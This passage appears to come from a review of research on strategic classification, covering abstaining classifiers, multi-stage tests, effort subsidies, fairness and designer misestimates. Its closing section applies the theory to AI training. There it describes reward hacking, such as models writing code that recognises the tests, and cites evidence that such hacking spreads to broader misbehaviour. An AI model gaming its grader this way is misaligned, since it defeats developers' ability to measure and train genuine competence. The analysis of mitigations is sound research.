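The multi-level tests let an agent stay at the same level when the result is neither good nor bad. Huang and colleagues compared this design with one that always promotes or relegates. With the other costs as in Case I and a gaming cost between about 0.3 and 0.4, all agents gamed when they could only move up or down, and none did when they could also stay. The decision maker's utility differed much less, at about 769 without the option to stay and 783 with it. The two designs performed alike once the cost of gaming exceeded 0.5.

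Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, study the same option in a single test where agents can game but not improve. The decision maker can accept, reject or abstain, which means declining to decide. Abstaining has a drawback for the decision maker, such as the time a manual check takes, and gives the agent nothing. They prove that the option never hurts a decision maker who uses it optimally, which is true almost by definition because the decision maker can choose never to abstain.

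In their worked example, agents have scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are qualified. The effort of gaming rises with the square of the distance moved, and gaming is worth it to an agent only for moves of at most K. The decision maker accepts scores above 0, so without abstention every agent between −K and 0 games its score up to 0 and passes. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and K is at most 2, the average loss is K/4.

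Now suppose the decision maker abstains on scores between −K and K, and each abstention adds c to the loss, where c is less than 0.5. Unqualified agents can no longer reach the accepted range, so none of them game. The decision maker abstains on unqualified agents with scores between −K and 0, and the loss falls to cK/4. With K = 1 and c = 0.3, it falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

This burdens qualified agents. Those between 0 and K used to pass without effort and now have to game their way up to K. When K is 1, they are a quarter of all agents, and their effort uses up a third of the value of a pass on average. For someone who is only just qualified, it uses up almost all of that value. The total amount of gaming is exactly the same as before, but qualified agents now do all of it.

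The decision maker in this example could eliminate the loss by raising the threshold to K, which would pass exactly the qualified agents, as in the exam case. Alkarmi and colleagues exclude this option by keeping the classifier fixed. Their result is therefore most useful to someone who has to work with an existing rule, such as a firm that buys its malware detector from a supplier.

Abstention can also increase gaming when gaming is easy. If K is 3 and the abstention cost is below 0.5, half as many unqualified agents game, but each has to move further. Their movement, averaged over all agents, rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

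### Agents who plan one step ahead

In the companion paper *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) study agents who think only about the next result. In their model, test results are partly random and there is no leg-up. A higher feature makes promotion more likely, and the test abstains most often when the result is close.

Short-sighted agents only game, whatever thresholds the decision maker sets, because the advantage of improvement is that it lasts and these agents consider only the next result. Huang and colleagues therefore compare two agents with fixed habits, one who never games and one who never improves. Each chooses the amount of effort that benefits them most in the current period.

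They prove that if the thresholds rise gradually enough, the honest agent spends most of the time near the top level. The dishonest agent's attribute falls to zero, and the agent stays around the highest level at which someone with no skill still finds gaming worthwhile. If the steps are small enough, the honest agent also has higher long-term utility, even though improvement costs more per unit. This condition fails when gaming is much cheaper or the reward is very large. The main simulations use costs of 0.80 and 0.75, so they test only a small difference.

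The comparison shows that regularly improving can be better for an agent than gaming, but a short-sighted agent has no reason to do it. When agents improved in fewer than about one period in ten and gamed in the rest, decisions were less accurate than when agents only gamed, because the occasional improvement let them reach more levels and cheat there too.

Huang and colleagues also used a learning algorithm to approximate the best policy for agents who plan far ahead and can both improve and game. With many small steps, these agents put more effort into improvement than into gaming. But smaller steps also made the tests less reliable at identifying an agent's level, so the decision maker's accuracy generally fell as the number of levels rose.

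## Who benefits, what the designer must know, and whether it applies to AI

Most of the results so far assume that everyone faces the same costs, but a student with an evening job may find studying harder than a classmate does. Jin and colleagues therefore consider two groups with the same spread of skill but different costs of effort. The pass mark must be the same for both groups, but the decision maker can offer each group its own discount.

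### Who gains from a subsidy

According to Theorem 5.3 of the 2022 paper, a self-interested decision maker's subsidy widens the gap between groups in quality gain, which is the rise in the share of a group that is qualified. Suppose studying and cheating cost 8 and 4 per unit in one group, and 10 and 5 in the other. The minimum effective discount is 4 in the first group and 5 in the second, so the same improvement costs the decision maker a quarter more in the second group. The second group's manipulation margin is also narrower, at 0.2 instead of 0.25. The decision maker therefore buys more improvement from the first group, which already had the advantage.

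When gaming costs less than improving, nobody improves without a subsidy, so the gap between the groups starts at zero. The subsidy widens it because one group gains more than the other, which doesn't mean that the second group becomes less skilled. The theorem may also have exceptions. If high costs keep out people who are probably qualified already, the decision maker makes fewer mistakes by helping them pass, so it may have reason to subsidise their group more.

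Jin and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government, could run the subsidy instead. It would charge the decision maker for the gain in accuracy, but no more than the gain is worth, and the charge would have to cover the cost of the subsidy, a condition economists call budget balance. The third party can spend the surplus from students who are worth subsidising on students who are not, whereas a self-interested decision maker would keep it.

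In the invented example with a threshold of 0.5, the decision maker subsidised students within 0.25 of the threshold. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and students follow the recommendations, a third party that spends the whole surplus can subsidise everyone within 0.375 of the threshold. The qualified share of the class then rises by about 10.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 under the decision maker.

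How the third party spends the surplus depends on its aim. Theorem 6.2 ranks the possible arrangements for two groups that differ only in their costs:

| Who provides the subsidy | Gaps between the groups | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Third party aiming for fairness | Smallest | Depends on the case |
| Nobody | Second smallest | Least |
| Self-interested decision maker | Second largest | More |
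| Third party aiming for efficiency | Largest | Most |

The ranking, which allows ties, applies to the gaps in quality gain, in pass rates and in pass rates among qualified people. A third party that wants as much improvement as possible spends more on the lower-cost group, because improvement is cheaper there. One that wants fairness would rather spend on the higher-cost group, but may have to subsidise the lower-cost group to raise the money, which widens the gap it wants to close. This conflict disappears if subsidising the higher-cost group pays for itself. Theorem 6.4 gives a condition under which a third party can close all three gaps at once. This condition is easiest to meet when the higher-cost group is a small minority.

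To simulate this, Jin and colleagues split white borrowers in the FICO data into two invented groups, with 80 per cent facing costs of 8 and 4 and the other 20 per cent facing costs of 10 and 5. The self-interested subsidy didn't change either group's acceptance rate, because it reached only people who would otherwise have gamed their way in. But it widened the gaps between the groups in quality gain and in acceptance among qualified borrowers. The fairness-oriented third party greatly reduced these gaps, and sometimes removed them. It also produced more improvement than the self-interested decision maker, but this is partly because Jin and colleagues selected fair subsidies that reached everyone the decision maker would have subsidised, and others too.

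The scheme relies on people revealing which group they belong to. Anyone who doesn't reveal it gets the smaller discount, which gives the higher-cost group a reason to do so. But someone with low costs could also claim the larger discount, so the third party would need a way to check which group people belong to.

Telling people what they could change to get a better decision, known as recourse, can also help them game the rule. Self-interested decision makers therefore often withhold this information, which particularly harms disadvantaged groups. Chen, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that subsidising recourse made decision makers provide more of it and reduced the unfairness.

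Another approach is to require the decision rule itself to be fair, for example by accepting the same share of each group. *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (2022), which Liu co-wrote with Zhang, Khalili and others, examines how this affects gaming. In its model, unqualified people can pay a fixed cost to imitate qualified ones, for example by hiring someone to sit an exam, and nobody can improve. Imitation helps most at intermediate thresholds, since a stand-in makes little difference when almost everyone passes or almost everyone fails. A fairness requirement moves each group's threshold towards or away from the point where imitation helps most. This often increases gaming in one group and reduces it in the other, but it can also increase or reduce gaming in both.

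Anticipating gaming can make decisions less fair. In one simulation that Zhang and colleagues ran on FICO data, the acceptance rate for qualified white borrowers was 13.6 percentage points higher than for qualified African-American borrowers when the lender ignored gaming, and 35.5 points higher when the lender anticipated it. They had no real data on the costs of gaming, so they assumed them.

### What the designer has to know

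Jin and colleagues assume that the decision maker knows how much each action raises each mark and how much each skill contributes to being qualified. In an appendix, they explain how a decision maker could learn both over several rounds. To learn which skills matter, it gives everyone the same decision for one round. Nobody then has a reason to study or cheat, so marks reflect real skill, and the decision maker can compare them with how people turn out. A bank would have to lend to people regardless of their credit scores, because it can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

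The effects of actions are harder to learn, because people don't take an action that has a cheaper substitute. The decision maker can get around this by discounting one action at a time so that people choose it, then measuring how much the average mark rises. Suppose everyone has a budget of 0.5 and the discount lowers the cost of studying to 0.25 per unit. Everyone then studies for two units, and if the average mark rises by 3, each unit adds 1.5. However, a university would have to subsidise any unused form of cheating to measure its effect. The method also measures only the effect on marks. Jin and colleagues assume that the decision maker already knows which actions raise skill.

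To use the repeated tests of Huang and colleagues, a designer must know how patient people are and how quickly their skills fade. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of errors in their first simulated case, where honest effort is relatively attractive, by giving the designer one wrong estimate at a time. The designer chose the thresholds and reward that would be best if the estimate were right, and the simulated agents responded according to the true values. The table shows the percentage of the designer's utility lost to each error, with the final share of gaming in brackets.

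| Wrong estimate | 30% too low | 10% too low | 10% too high | 30% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention factor | 0.2 (0%) | 0.4 (0%) | 82.4 (100%) | 81.3 (100%) |
| Discount factor | 0.1 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) | 32.8 (28%) | 50.9 (100%) |
| Improvement cost | 15.2 (99%) | 1.3 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| Gaming cost | 0.1 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) | 2.6 (0%) | 12.0 (0%) |
| Leg-up | 0.0 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) |

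A small error in the retention factor does so much damage because it leads to a large error in estimated upkeep. The true factor is 0.8, so agents lose 20 per cent of their attribute each period. A designer who overestimates the factor by 10 per cent expects them to lose 12 per cent. Upkeep is therefore two thirds higher than the designer planned, and the agents turn to gaming to hold their levels. The results for a 30 per cent overestimate are harder to interpret, because the retention and discount factors would both be 1.04 and the model requires them to be below 1.

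Errors in the leg-up do no harm, but the leg-up has little effect in this case anyway. The test doesn't show what would happen if the design relied on a large leg-up, or if the designer made several errors at once. Huang and colleagues advise designers to be cautious and assume that people forget faster, are less patient and find improvement harder than the best estimates suggest.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that the designer has a 30 to 50 per cent tolerance for wrong parameters. That figure comes from comparing the minimum cost of gaming below which no design can induce improvement with the higher minimum that Theorem 4.2 requires. Across the values that Huang and colleagues tried, the higher minimum was 1.06 to 1.97 times the lower.

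The tolerance therefore concerns only the cost of gaming, and only whether some design could still work, not whether a design based on a wrong estimate will. The 82.4 per cent loss is more relevant to a designer who has to estimate how fast people forget.

All these results also assume that people respond in the best possible way, which is the usual assumption in the field, according to *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025). *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested this assumption in an online study with 100 people. Participants advised a relative on how to divide ten hours between parts of a college application, such as a CV and a cover letter. A chart showed them how much each part counted, and the first few hours on any part raised its score the most.

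When two parts counted about equally, 21 of 27 participants found a best answer. With two parts of clearly different weights, only 5 of 24 did, and with four parts of different weights, only 1 of 24 did. Most participants spent too little time on the part that mattered most. People may therefore respond to a single pass mark roughly as the models predict, but carefully chosen weights may encourage less studying than a decision maker expects.

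In a field experiment in Nairobi, *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* found that decision rules designed to withstand gaming outperformed standard machine learning when people knew the rules. Neither study offered people a discount on honest effort or a series of promotions. Only theorems and simulations support those mechanisms, and nobody appears to have tested them on people.

### Whether the models fit AI training

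AI developers have a similar problem with measures. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or a reward model, a second model that often scores answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises such a score while bypassing or undermining what the developer intended.

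In strategic classification terms, the developer is the decision maker, the score is the feature, and the quality the developer wants is the attribute. A model improves if it learns to write correct programs, but it is gaming the score if it learns to write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

Liu's papers discuss people such as students and borrowers, but other researchers have applied similar theory to AI. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the design of a reward model as a Stackelberg game, aiming to serve users well while limiting reward hacking. Its method consistently improved techniques that steer a model's answers while it is in use. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which also takes an incentive-based approach, cites evidence that training on human feedback can make people more likely to approve of wrong answers,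 including on programming tasks.

The comparison is weakest on costs. A student gives up time and effort to study, but a model in training gives up nothing comparable. The nearest equivalent is probably how hard it is for the training algorithm to find a behaviour. If a model finds a shortcut in one attempt out of 100 and a proper solution in one out of 1,000, training will at first reinforce the shortcut ten times as often. Reinforcement then makes the shortcut more frequent, so gaming becomes easier with use, whereas the model of Jin and colleagues assumes constant unit costs.

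The lesson about substitutes applies better to AI. If a shortcut earns the same score as a proper solution and is easier to find, demanding a higher score won't remove it. A second measure can help if good work raises both scores and each shortcut raises only one, as with the teacher who grades both homework and a test.

To reward good work, the developer also has to distinguish it from gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that this is a question about cause and effect. They give the example of a company that selects software engineers by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's chances without raising their skill. The data on contributions and skill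 may look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing rules that reward improvement could also be used to discover causes. If two variables are linked but it is unclear which affects the other, a designer could treat one as the quality to improve, let people change only the other, and use the method to look for a rule that leads to improvement. If such a rule exists, the variable people can change is a cause of the quality; otherwise, the quality affects that variable. Observational data alone generally can't settle the direction, so the method must draw on experiments or prior knowledge.

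They add that good incentives are possible without causal reasoning, but unlikely. A rule also doesn't have to measure a cause directly. An exam mark does not cause skill, but it can still encourage studying if studying is the easiest way to raise it.

AI developers have an advantage over universities here because they can easily experiment on a model. They can run the same model on tests it has never seen, or change the grader and see whether the model still performs well. This works well for programs and other tasks with checkable answers, but less well when human approval is the only available measure, because people may approve of a wrong answer if they can't tell it is wrong.

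An AI developer can also offer a rough equivalent of a subsidy by making good behaviour easier to learn, through worked examples or simpler starting tasks, much as a university can provide tutoring. Increasing the reward for a high score is more like paying a bonus for high marks, which also strengthens the incentive to game the score. But the developer must be able to recognise good behaviour to provide worked examples of it, so the causal problem remains.

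The argument for repeated tests is harder to apply to AI, because it depends on improvement lasting while gaming has to be repeated. A shortcut that a model learns in training can last as well as a skill. In the exam example, with both factors at 0.8, studying has an effective cost of 2.88 and cheating costs 4. If the ability to cheat lasted as well as skill, the effective cost of cheating would fall by the same proportion as that of studying, to 1.44, and cheating would again be the better choice. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* also cites evidence that reward hacking learned in real coding environments can lead to broader misbehaviour.

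A developer can make shortcuts less durable by changing the tests between rounds of training. With the same costs, studying would be the better choice only if less than 35 per cent of a shortcut's benefit carried over to the next round.
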